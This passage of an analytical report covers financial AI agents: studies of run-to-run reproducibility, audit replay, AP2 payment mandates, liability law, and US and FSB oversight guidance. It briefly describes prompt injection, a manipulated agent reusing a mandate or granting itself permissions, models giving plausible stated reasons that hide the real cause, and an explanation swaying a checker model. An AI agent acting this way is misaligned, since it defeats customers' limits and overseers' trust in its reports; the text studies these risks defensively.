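Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about company filings, writing client summaries and turning requests into database queries. They ran each model on each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for 480 runs in total. At zero temperature, two small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave identical text every time. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 12.5% of runs. They conclude that banks should use small models for regulated work.

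The experiment doesn't support such a broad rule. Only one of the five models had more than about 70 billion parameters, so its poor result may reflect how it was built or run rather than its size. Sixteen identical answers out of 16 are also compatible with a true rate of about 81%. Requiring identical text is stricter than a treasury needs, since two summaries that differ by one word can support the same transfer. Khatchadourian and Franco acknowledge that they measured repeatability, not correctness.

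When a model repeats a case, its decisions vary much less than its text. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to two Claude models on their provider's servers, many times each. One model departed from its usual decision once in 320 runs. The other did so once in 960, when it referred a credit application that it normally approved. But a model can reach the same decision through different work. In July 2026 Khatchadourian ran two current models three times on each of 100 invented cases, half about suspicious transactions and half about faulty financial data. DFAH-Bench reports the results for the cases with complete records.

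| Average share of runs that matched the most common result | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Same tools in the same order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Same tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs per case, the lowest possible score is 33%, so the bottom row is worse than it looks. Some differences between runs are harmless, such as a reworded note to a colleague, but others change the evidence. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the repair history using slightly different phrases across runs. One run found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. All three runs passed the problem to a person, so someone who compared only decisions would have seen no difference.

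In the earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4 handled a trade with a negative price three times and decided to quarantine it each time, but only one run recorded a call to the tool that alerts a person. In the other two, nobody may have learned that the trade was stuck. The model made the same decision in every run for 84% of the study's 50 data cases, but used the same sequence of tools in every run for only 26%.

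These percentages depend on how many times the researcher runs each case, so a vendor's claim of consistency means little without that number. A system that gives its usual answer 90% of the time, and a single alternative otherwise, will give the same answer every time in 73% of tests with three runs but only 43% of tests with eight.

Agents with narrower jobs behave more repeatably. Khatchadourian gave two small models a reconciliation task in which every case required the same four lookups, and ran each of 50 cases eight times. Apart from one case that he excluded because of formatting errors, both models repeated every decision, input and result exactly. A treasury that fixes the order of the steps in advance loses some flexibility but can compare the agent's work much more easily from one day to the next.

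### Reconstructing a decision and running it again

"Replaying" an agent's decision can mean reconstructing it from stored records or running the agent again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that does the first. It stores every response from the model and the tools, together with a fingerprint of the request that produced it. During a replay, it returns the stored response to each matching request without running the model, so the result is always the same. But if someone has edited the instructions, the requests no longer match, and by default the software gets new answers from the model. An auditor who didn't realise this could mistake a new answer for an old one.

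If a bank runs the agent again with live tools, the tools return today's balance instead of the one from March, so a different result may have nothing to do with the model. Khatchadourian recommends freezing the tools' responses for this reason. But the agent may then request something it didn't request the first time, such as the balance of a different account, and the frozen record won't contain a response.

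Auditors mainly need to reconstruct the original decision from its records, because rerunning the agent can't establish what it read that day or who had authorised the transfer. A new run shows only what the agent would do now, which helps staff test a model before expanding its permissions or see how a missing file affects its forecasts. J.P. Morgan's promise of a "replay button" for auditors is realistic if it means reconstructing the original decision.

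In a system that separates proposals from permissions, auditors can still rerun the deterministic part exactly. Given the recorded request for $25.7 million and that day's limits, the checking program must again refuse the request and allow $15 million. If it doesn't, either the record or the program has changed. A treasury can let auditors rerun more of the system by using ordinary code for the sweep formula and the model only for the forecast.

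### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Many agents also store an explanation of each decision. The cash manager experiment showed that the explanation can be wrong even when the decision is sound, and Han doubts that such explanations reliably reflect how the agent reached its answer.

Han supports this doubt with experiments from 2023. In one, researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Models have changed a lot since, and there is still little direct evidence on financial agents in 2026. Han didn't measure how faithful the agents' explanations are. In his earlier study, Khatchadourian couldn't check whether the agents' statements matched their evidence because the logs were incomplete.

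An AI agent's stated concern about a risk can be only loosely connected to what it does. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models run the finances of a simulated lending company. At the start, GPT-5.4 noted that the business had generated only $170,000 in operating cash over a year, while new lending had used up $52.1 million. It called this the key signal, then dismissed the risk because of a single forecast and never returned to it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that won the benchmark, also concluded that the risk was low, but it requested new funding by the third month. Someone reading the two conclusions could not have predicted which company would raise money. These two examples don't show how common the problem is.

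A tester can check a stated reason by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the decision changes. Han did this with a simple statistical credit model. When he altered any of three factors in the model's stated reasons for refusing a loan, the refusal became a referral, as those reasons implied. With a language model, one new run proves little because the answer may vary anyway, but a tester can compare many runs with and without the factor.

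In Khatchadourian's test of an expired banking offer, a checking model that picked from fixed categories approved the offer in 18 of 20 runs when it saw the proposing agent's explanation and in 1 of 20 when it didn't. The other checker never approved the offer in either condition. Removing the explanation also made the text shorter, and all of the runs came from a single task, so the test doesn't prove that the explanation persuaded the checker. But an agent's account of its reasons can do harm if another model uses it to grant permission.

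A treasury should therefore keep the agent's explanation but treat it as a claim. If the agent wrote that tomorrow's payments would be low because wages had gone out yesterday, the auditor can check the payroll date but not whether that belief actually produced the forecast.

### How strong the verifiability gap argument is

The gap between required and retained evidence, which Han calls the "verifiability gap", can widen even if the firm changes nothing, because much of the evidence depends on a provider that can change the model at any time. Han concludes that a firm should reapprove an agent's authority whenever the model, the tools or the arrangement of agents changes.

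Han's experiments support the claim that model changes break reproducibility. He ran the 32 invented cases on four releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The usual verdicts were the same in the first two releases, but after that they changed in 3 cases, always towards caution. Refreshing his simple credit model also changed 23 of 1,937 decisions while barely affecting its overall accuracy, so the effect doesn't require a language model. A firm can save old versions of a small model that it runs itself, but it usually can't save those of a model that runs on a provider's servers.

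Han also found that rearranging agents can change decisions as much as replacing the model. He compared a single agent with a chain of ten, using the same model and cases for both. At zero temperature, each arrangement gave the same verdicts every time, but their verdicts matched on only 16 of the 32 cases. A treasury that adds a "risk agent" and a "compliance agent" to its sweep process is also changing its policy on risk, even if it regards the agents as extra checking. Han argues convincingly for a new approval after such a change, though he used a small model here and the chain's instructions may have influenced the result.

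The argument is weaker if it implies that firms must be able to rerun every decision. Nobody can rerun a human treasurer's decision either, so auditors rely on documents, approvals and bank records. Han's definition allows for this. If the standard of proof is a reliable reconstruction, a good audit trail can meet that standard even after the provider has retired the model.

A useless system can also be perfectly reproducible, as Han himself shows. At zero temperature, one small model gave the same verdicts in the same words every time it was run on 32 real credit applications, but it approved all of them, including 12 that the older credit model had rejected.

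Small changes in a model also affect sweeps less than they affect credit decisions. A small shift in a score can turn an approval into a refusal, but if a new version forecasts payments of $12.1 million instead of $12 million, the sweep shrinks by only $100,000. The exceptions are amounts close to a limit or an approval threshold, where a small shift determines whether a person sees the transfer. A treasury has the most reason to keep complete records of these sweeps.

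Even a complete record can fail to explain why an agent made a particular forecast. If the payroll file was missing, the list of inputs explains the $2 million forecast. If the agent read the file and disregarded it, the record shows that it did so but may never show why. A treasury can accept that uncertainty when the worst likely result is an account a few million dollars below its buffer, but it shouldn't when the same forecast could overdraw the account.

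## Payments made by an agent on a customer's behalf

When an agent shops for a customer, the merchant and the customer's bank have to decide whether to accept a payment from software that someone else may control. Unlike a treasury, which can check its agent's proposals with its own software and against its own records, they need proof that the customer gave the agent permission. Payment companies have begun to build systems that supply this proof.

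### What Santander and Mastercard tested

On 2 March 2026, Santander (2026) and Mastercard (2026) jointly announced what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment executed by an AI agent. The agent used Mastercard Agent Pay, the card network's scheme for such payments, and the company PayOS coordinated the steps. The payment ran on Santander's live systems in a controlled environment, and the companies described it as a pilot rather than a commercial launch.

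According to the announcement, Agent Pay lets agents pay "within predefined limits and permissions". The companies didn't disclose those limits, what the agent bought, who sold it, how much it cost or whether a person confirmed the purchase. The only human role their description implies is setting the limits beforehand.

The test showed that existing card systems can carry a payment of this kind. It is very weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails half the time has an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Electronic Payments International reports earlier Agent Pay transactions in Australia in January, with a Commonwealth Bank debit card, and in New Zealand in February, with Westpac. Both banks are regulated, so the companies' further claim to the first agentic payment "within a regulated banking framework" can only be true of Europe.

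### How a mandate works

The public documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows in detail how a customer's permission can accompany a payment. Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, which replace passwords.

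AP2 is built on mandates, which are recorded, checkable authorisations that specify what an agent may buy or pay, for whom and within what limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for what the customer is buying and a payment mandate for how she pays. If she is present, she sees the final basket and signs both mandates, which corresponds to acting with approval. If she is absent, the agent acts alone within limits she signed earlier.

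AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example of a purchase without the customer present. The agent may buy one pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9, from one shop, for at most $200, within one hour.

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates containing these limits, based on what the customer asked for.
2. The customer reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by deterministic software, and confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint. The software adds a digital signature, which would no longer match if anyone changed the text. The mandates also name the agent's own signing key, so that no other agent can use them.
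3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a statement of its contents and the $199 price. The agent then writes "closed" mandates for that exact basket and signs them.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the company that holds the customer's card details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks the signatures, the payee and the amount, then releases a payment token for this purchase. The card network may check them too.
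5. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandates. The shop confirms that the basket hasn't changed and holds only what the customer allowed. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and the customer's bank approves or declines the card payment.
6. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts, including for anything they refuse.

In the example, the agent signed the payment 13 seconds after the open mandates were created. If the price had been $205, the wallet would have withheld the token. The wallet and the shop must run these checks in deterministic code, even if they use AI elsewhere. They must also refuse a mandate containing a type of limit their software doesn't recognise, but they can then ask the customer to approve the purchase herself.

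AP2's rules are based on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which planted text, such as text on a web page, tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on limits that the agent can't change.

### Gaps in the limits

AP2 claims that these checks strictly limit how much harm a bad choice can cause. Whether they do depends on how companies implement them, and three details could cause problems.

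A manipulated agent might use the same open mandate for two baskets at once. The protocol forbids this, but wallets and card networks are only allowed, not required, to reject the second basket. If none of them checks, a $200 limit could lead to two $199 purchases. As with the treasury's two simultaneous $11 million requests, the remedy is to record the first before acting on it, so the wallet should mark the mandate as used before it releases the first token.

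The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, so $200 appears as 20000, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. The limit on total spending seems to be in dollars. A programmer who took 20000 for dollars would let the agent spend $20,000. Version 0.2 is an early release, and a test with a few known amounts would expose the mistake. Without one, the software could apply the wrong limit exactly as written, just as Citibank's loan software followed the instructions it was given.

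Finally, AP2 lets the agent's provider sign an open mandate in the customer's place once the customer has agreed on the provider's screen. The sneaker example appears to use a provider's key. The merchant then relies on the provider's assurance that the customer agreed. The provider must prevent the agent from using the key, because otherwise the agent could grant itself permissions.

### One record, two different customers

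The sneaker purchase fits its mandate. The agent bought the right shoe in the right size from the right shop, for a dollar less than the limit, and the shop sent it by standard delivery. A customer who only wanted the shoes has no reason to complain.

Suppose a second customer signs the same mandate but has told her agent that she needs the shoes for a wedding on Saturday. The agent chooses the same basket, and the shoes arrive on Tuesday. Every check succeeds, because version 0.2 defines only two kinds of limit for a checkout, the permitted shops and the permitted items. The mandates and receipts look the same as the first customer's. Only the conversation with the agent would show the difference, and the protocol keeps prompts from merchants and payment companies to protect customers' privacy.

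The record can therefore show what permission the agent had, which basket it chose and that the payment stayed within the limits, but not that buying the shoes was a good decision. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says banks, courts and regulators still need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. The second customer could answer all three questions even if the purchase left them without shoes for the wedding.

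A developer could add a limit on the delivery date, since AP2 lets anyone define new limits. But shops that didn't recognise it would have to refuse the mandate, so each new limit would leave the agent fewer shops to buy from until the others updated their software. The customer would also have to think of the limit in advance.

The agent can also make the mistake earlier, when it writes the mandate that limits its own actions. If the customer wears a British size 9 and the agent writes an American size 9, she may approve the mandate without noticing. The record will then show that she asked for the wrong size. A trusted surface that displayed her original request beside the draft would give her a better chance of catching the error.

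Anyone investigating the purchase would therefore need a second record from the agent's provider, showing the conversation, the offers the agent saw and the model version it used. AP2 doesn't require this record. It also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the mandates and receipts or how an investigator would obtain them.

### What the law expects the payer to know

EU law and the UK rules derived from it require a two-step identity check on online payments, called strong customer authentication. They also require the payer to know the amount and the payee, and a change to either cancels her approval.

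A purchase with the customer present fits these rules well, because she sees the final price and the shop's name before she signs. An open mandate doesn't fit them well, because the customer signs it without knowing the final price. The sneaker customer knew the shop and the maximum price, but if she had permitted five shops, she wouldn't have known the payee either.

Existing law offers some ways around this, none of which fits well.

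- With a card, a customer can authenticate an exact amount for a merchant to reserve, as hotels often ask guests to do. She could approve $200 for the shop, which would then charge $199. This works only if she has already chosen the merchant.
- The exemption for low-risk payments could cover a €199 pair of shoes if the payment firm's fraud rate is low enough. The firm makes that decision, so the customer can't count on it, and the payment firms generally bear the loss if the payment turns out to be unauthorised.
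- For subscriptions and similar arrangements, the customer authenticates once and the merchant collects later payments without her. It's doubtful that an agent's purchase qualifies, because the agent starts the payment on the customer's behalf and the merchant only responds.

The EU and UK rules exempt dedicated corporate payment systems from authentication requirements if regulators are satisfied that the systems are equally secure. A manufacturer whose agent sends payments through such a system may not need an employee to authenticate each one, so its own approval checks matter more.

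### Where the Mills Review finds the strain

Mills also finds that payment frameworks are designed for a human to approve each payment and don't fit agents that act under delegated authority. The review uses a five-step autonomy scale to show where other rules become harder to apply, including the Consumer Duty, which requires UK financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

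| Human's role | Example of what the AI does | Nearest autonomy level | How well the Consumer Duty works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Summarises a product's terms | Assist | Works |
| Collaborator | Compares savings accounts with the user | Assist or recommend | Works |
| Consultant | Builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Recommend | Works, with questions about fair value |
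| Approver | Prepares a transfer for approval | Act with approval | Consent and understanding become harder to prove |
| Observer | Carries out actions within agreed limits and logs them | Act alone | Existing consent rules may not be enough |

Mills likewise expects the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable, to work for the first three roles but to come under increasing strain once the human only approves or observes. For customers, the main difficulty is consent. Someone who agrees once to an agent's continuing activity may not understand the thousands of decisions that follow, and may lose money before noticing a problem.

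The Mills review doesn't propose replacing the rulebook. One of its seven recommendations is that the FCA work towards a trusted protocol for agents, in which customers grant limited, revocable mandates in advance. AP2 provides for limits better than for revocation. It recommends that mandates expire as soon as practical and that the agent's provider give users a way to manage active ones. A customer who no longer trusts her agent would be better off cancelling its mandates through her bank than through the agent's provider.

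The FCA presents the recommendations as proposals for its board and executives to consider, so they aren't yet policy. Mills reports that the government has announced agentic payments as one of its key measures for growth and innovation, which gives firms some reason to expect the rules to change. Until they do, a firm that lets agents pay while customers are away has to fit those payments into rules written for people.

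### Who bears the loss

The answer depends mainly on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. The table covers consumers, and several of its entries are uncertain because legislators wrote the rules before AI agents could make purchases.

| What went wrong | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid more than its mandate allowed | The bank normally refunds an unauthorised payment | Strong protection for credit cards, possibly none for debit cards |
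| The agent stayed within its mandate but chose badly | The customer bears the loss unless she can return the purchase | The same, though rights to return goods are weaker |
| A criminal manipulated the agent within its mandate | Unclear, but the signed mandate suggests that the customer authorised the payment | Unclear for the same reason |

In the EU and the UK, a bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the customer disputes a payment, the bank can't rely solely on its record that someone used her card. A signed mandate is much better evidence. AP2 describes its records as non-repudiable, meaning that the signer can't plausibly deny them. A mandate therefore protects customers when an agent exceeds its limits, and merchants and banks when an agent makes a poor choice within them. If customers give an agent their banking passwords instead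 of a mandate, the bank may accuse them of gross negligence and refuse a refund.

American law distinguishes more sharply between types of card. A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but use isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. For debit cards, the official commentary on Regulation E, the main consumer rule, says that a consumer who gives someone access to her account is fully liable even if that person exceeds the authority she gave, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human or an organisation, so it's unclear whether this provision would apply to an AI agent or to the company behind it. If it did, an American with a debit card could have to pay for a $250 pair of shoes bought under a $200 mandate, while a European in the same position would have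 a strong claim to a refund.

If an agent makes a bad choice within its mandate, the customer's best remedy is usually to return the purchase. Online shoppers in the EU and the UK can generally do so within 14 days without giving a reason, although they may have to pay the postage. The United States has no such general federal right, so customers there depend on the shop's policy, which allows returns for 30 days in AP2's example. A card dispute is unlikely to help, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. Legislation in almost every American state also confirms that software can form a contract without any human reviewing it.

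The customer could instead blame the agent's provider, but software companies commonly limit their liability in their terms of service. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, cover software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, not for a disappointing purchase. AP2 doesn't assign liability, but it provides evidence that card networks could use when they write their own rules. Those rules may matter more to shoppers than the protocol does.

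Companies generally have less protection than consumers. In the EU and the UK, all but the smallest can agree with their bank to give up several of these rights. In the United States, a company can be bound by a transfer it never authorised if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. The manufacturer's contract with its bank should therefore specify who pays for an agent's mistakes before the manufacturer lets one release the €48,000. AP2 wouldn't solve this for supplier payments yet. Its documentation lists bank transfers among later additions, and it identifies payees by name and website, which wouldn't reveal that a forged letter had changed the supplier's bank account.

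### When it is worth asking the customer

Companies that build these systems argue that asking customers for constant confirmation would defeat the systems' purpose. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited tickets the moment they go on sale. If the agent had to wait for a customer who was asleep or in a meeting, the customer would miss the tickets. Mills argues that without suitable foundations, agents will depend on repeated human intervention and their benefits will be smaller or come later.

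This argument is stronger for some purchases than for others. Let e be the chance that the agent has chosen wrongly and L the loss from a wrong choice after any refund. Let q be the chance that the offer disappears while the agent waits, S the amount the customer would gain from the offer, and t the value of the trouble of answering. If she would catch every mistake, asking her is worthwhile roughly when

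e × L > q × S + t

With invented but plausible figures, an error rate of 5% and $1 for the customer's trouble, the results differ widely.

| Purchase | Loss if wrong | Chance of missing the offer | Gain from the offer | Expected loss from not asking | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returnable shoes | $10 postage | 2% | $20 | $0.50 | $1.40 |
| Non-refundable hotel room | $400 | 2% | $50 | $20 | $2 |
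| Concert tickets in high demand | $1,000 | 30% | $200 | $50 | $61 |

The agent can reasonably buy the shoes without asking, but it should ask about the hotel room, where a mistake is expensive and waiting does very little harm. For the tickets, buying without asking is slightly better at an error rate of 5%, but asking is better above 6.1%. A treasury could make the same comparison for early-payment discounts, which rarely expire within an hour.

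Event tickets, Google's example, are among the riskiest purchases to delegate. The 14-day right to return online purchases in the EU and the UK doesn't cover tickets for a particular date, so the customer would have to resell unwanted ones or bear the loss.

Consumers seem less enthusiastic than the companies. Mills reports that one in five UK adults are open to AI making decisions for them, and that trust, control and access would determine whether people adopt financial agents. About 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, although few people realise that they wouldn't have the same formal routes to compensation as with regulated advice. Someone who wrongly expects compensation may give an agent more freedom than they would if they knew they would bear the loss.

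A customer can sometimes reduce the risk without slowing the agent down. AP2's documentation gives the example of a customer who wants two tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. No merchant's software can check whether a seat is "near the main stage", but the agent could show her the seating plan the day before the sale and include only the blocks she picks in the mandate. The agent could then buy within seconds of the sale opening, and the merchant's software would reject any other seats.

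## Supervisors' guidance in 2026: the United States and the Financial Stability Board

A mandate helps a merchant decide whether to accept an agent's payment. A bank that runs its own agents also has to answer to its supervisor, who will want to know how the bank tests and limits them. In April 2026 American bank regulators replaced their guidance on quantitative models with a version that excludes AI agents. Six months later the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, published recommendations that address agents directly.

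### What the 2011 guidance asked of a model

Model risk management is a bank's practice of testing, documenting, monitoring and limiting the quantitative models it relies on. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this practice in April 2011. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

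A bank could apply this guidance to a model that forecasts the next day's payments, like the one behind the treasury sweep. The developers had to show that the design was sound, for example by explaining why forecast errors should follow a normal distribution and what happens on tax days. People who hadn't built the model then had to test it, with enough independence and authority to force changes. Once the model was in use, staff had to check that its data still arrived as expected and that colleagues used it only for its intended purpose, and compare its forecasts with the actual payments.

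Comparing forecasts with outcomes works well for a stable model. Suppose a bank's model estimates an amount that payments should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 business days, the bank would expect payments to exceed that amount two or three times. If the estimate were right, seven or more would happen only about one time in 70, so a validator who counted seven would have good reason to suspect the model.

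Suppose an agent makes the forecast and its instructions or tools change every month, so each version runs for about 21 business days. Even if payments exceed the stated amount on 5% of days, five times as often as they should, a version has a 34% chance (0.95²¹) of finishing its month without a miss. SR 11-7 expected banks to validate a model again after a material change. It is hard to say which changes to an agent are material, since one added sentence in its instructions may alter its decisions more than a new data source would.

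The other checks are also harder to apply. Nobody can explain how a language model processes a supplier's letter in the way a developer can justify a formula. SR 11-7 was built around models that turn data into numbers, but an agent may produce an email and a payment file, and the bank has to judge whether the agent should have sent either.

### What the April 2026 guidance covers

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a new version (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). It defines a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The word "complex" is new, and the definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules that have no such theory behind them. The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI because they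 consider both "novel and rapidly evolving".

Applied to the kinds of system that banks use for payments, the definition has these results.

| System | Position under the April guidance |
|---|---|
| A fraud score learned from past card payments | A model |
| A statistical forecast of tomorrow's payments | A model |
| A rule that pays when invoice, order and account match | Not a model |
| A hard limit on transfers | Not a model |
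| A language-model agent that prepares or releases payments | Excluded as agentic AI |

If a bank combined a forecast, an agent that proposes transfers and a separate program that enforces limits, the guidance would help only with the forecast. A validator who tested the forecasting formula might not discover that the agent could fail to find the payroll file if someone renamed it.

The OCC's bulletin doesn't define agentic AI, so some systems are hard to classify. The reinforcement-learning system that recommends transfers for 27 accounts looks like an ordinary model, because it generates no text and staff make the decisions. If it could move the money by itself, a bank could plausibly call it agentic. Giving a system more autonomy could therefore remove it from the guidance's scope just when the bank needs more evidence about it.

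The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also matter to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business that is unusual for a community bank. The OCC withdrew several older documents at the same time, including its examiners' booklet on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

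The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. SR 11-7 wasn't law either, and a 2021 agency rule already barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. But many banks had organised whole departments around SR 11-7, and the 2026 text gives them more freedom to decide what is worth doing.

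In April the agencies also planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies use such requests to gather evidence and opinions from banks and others, not to tell banks what controls an agent needs.

### What still binds American banks

The guidance leaves out agents, but existing law still applies to their use. Federal safety-and-soundness standards require a bank to have internal controls and information systems suited to its size and activities, and a regulator can require a bank that falls short to submit a plan for fixing the problem. Sanctions law can penalise a bank for a prohibited payment even if nobody there knew it was prohibited. A lender that refuses someone credit must be able to give specific reasons, whether a person or an AI system made the decision.

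Stockbrokers are also subject to the market access rule, which the SEC enforced against Knight Capital. FINRA, the industry body that oversees them, warns that AI agents may act without meaningful human validation, or beyond their authority, if firms don't define and enforce clear boundaries, according to Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI*.

These duties mostly describe results. They prohibit a bank from paying a sanctioned company, but they don't specify how many test payments an agent should handle correctly before the bank lets it release real ones.

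### Room to experiment, or a gap

There is a good case for leaving agents out of the guidance for now. If the agencies had applied guidance about numerical estimates to agents, banks would have produced long validation reports with little information about how an agent handles a forged letter. The exclusion lets a bank try an agent on low-risk work, such as fetching the documents for an invoice, and develop suitable tests. The agencies can then draw on the results when they write guidance for agents.

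The objection is that the guidance now recommends more checks for less powerful systems. It recommends independent validation and regular outcome checks for a statistical score that can only hold a payment, but makes no recommendations for an agent that can release the payment.

The exclusion changes banks' legal duties very little because the guidance isn't enforceable. The main drawback is uncertainty. A bank with a fraud model knows roughly what an examiner will ask about it. But if a bank's agent makes the same $2 million payment twice, the examiner will apply the general standard for internal controls, and there is no agreed list of which controls would have been adequate. Some banks may therefore avoid useful agents, while others may take the lack of guidance to mean that regulators don't object.

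A bank can still use the 2011 principles if it tests the whole system, including the model, instructions, tools and permissions. For example, it could mix 50 forged letters into a set of old invoices and run the agent on the set after every change. If the agent catches all 50, the bank can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of forgeries of that kind. The test would take an afternoon, instead of months of waiting for real losses, but it would not show how well the agent catches other kinds of forgery.

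### What the FSB proposed in June

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft of 10 June, gives details that the American guidance leaves out. It lists 12 practices that financial firms of all types can choose from, with more robust versions for large firms and critical functions. The practices don't create an international standard or legal duties, but Skadden, a law firm, considers them likely to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Orrick (2026), another law firm, notes that the FSB didn't develop them for the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models, although some would help with those risks too.

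In Practice 10, the FSB asks firms to match human oversight to how important and risky a use is and to how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is. It lists six common forms of oversight.

| FSB's term | What people do | FSB's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Health insurance claims |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from other AI tools | Automated performance alerts |
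| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A chatbot that passes frustrated customers to staff |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits | AI agents |
| Kill switch | Stop the system or restrict what it does | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against its decisions | Refused loans |

These forms work at different times. A customer can successfully appeal a refused loan weeks later, but neither an appeal nor a kill switch can reverse a final real-time gross settlement (RTGS) payment, so large transfers depend on the forms that work before the money is sent.

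The draft's advice on agents that make payments reflects this. It suggests requiring human approval, or authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value. It also suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment, and keeping an audit trail of the agent's transactions. A firm that adopted all of these measures would give its agents at most the "act with approval" level of autonomy for payments.

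Other suggestions would make the approval more reliable. Firms should reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions, and investigate when people approve everything an agent recommends or constantly override it. The staff who monitor a system should not be the ones who designed it. These are sensible responses to the failures at Citibank, where three people approved the same mistake.

The FSB also recommends recording which tools an agent used, what it did at each important step and how it judged whether it had succeeded. The tool record is especially useful because it can reveal that an agent is going beyond its task, for example by reading unrelated customer files, before it does any damage. The draft also recommends recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point. Firms should treat this reasoning as the agent's unverified account of why it acted.

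Human approval also depends on the bank knowing that the approvers are real employees. The draft describes a scenario from a British collection of exercises for financial firms, in which a criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts. Two fake employees could then authorise each other's payments, even under a rule requiring two approvals.

### Oversight of hundreds of steps

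The FSB didn't expect people to watch everything an agent does. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB acknowledges in its draft that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. If an agent takes 200 steps with a 0.1% chance of error at each, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 18%. Having a person review every step would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

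The draft therefore puts agents mainly under "human-in-command", where people set the boundaries but don't approve each decision. It also suggests another AI system may have to help with monitoring. Using one to notice unusual patterns, such as an agent suddenly contacting many new suppliers, is reasonable. Letting it grant permission is riskier, because one of Khatchadourian's checking models was consistently wrong.

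The Asian Banker also describes a case from the draft in which staff approve every fraud rule an agent proposes before it goes live. Each approved rule then applies to thousands of later decisions, so staff can review it much more carefully than they could review each decision.

### What changed in October

The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. The FSB had strengthened its recommendations on agents, as CNA reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, but the main changes are smaller than that headline suggests.

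| Subject | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of oversight | Depends on importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability | Keeps these factors and calls more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses |
| When an agent must ask | Approval at "appropriate checkpoints" for high-risk actions or steps outside its original scope | Clear, risk-based triggers for approval |
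| Comparison with people | Adapt staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents don't reason like humans |

InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) describes the link between oversight and autonomy as part of the final version, but the draft already included it. The firmer language on approval triggers is more useful, because a firm that only promised to approve "high-risk" payments could decide afterwards what it had meant. With a written trigger, the agent's developers know when to stop it and an auditor can check whether it should have stopped.

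Risk-based triggers for approval should depend on more than the payment amount. If a manufacturer required approval only above €50,000, its agent could pay the €48,000 invoice to a criminal's account without approval. A second trigger for changed bank details would catch that payment. A third could apply to the total paid to one supplier in a week.

The final text also recommends forbidding some actions outright, such as those that exceed the risk a bank is willing to take, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* (2026). Banks should train and run agents in secure environments, for example isolated ones with only the data and tools downloaded beforehand. Where isolation isn't possible, they should limit the agents' contact with other systems, networks and agents. A payment agent can't send payments from an isolated environment, but it can prepare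 the payment file there for a separate program to send.

### Why agents make poor "synthetic employees"

The comparison with employees had some practical value. A firm gives each employee a separate login, grants only the access the job requires and closes the account when the person leaves. The draft recommended individual identifiers and minimal permissions for agents too, and a firm can apply both without thinking of an agent as a member of staff.

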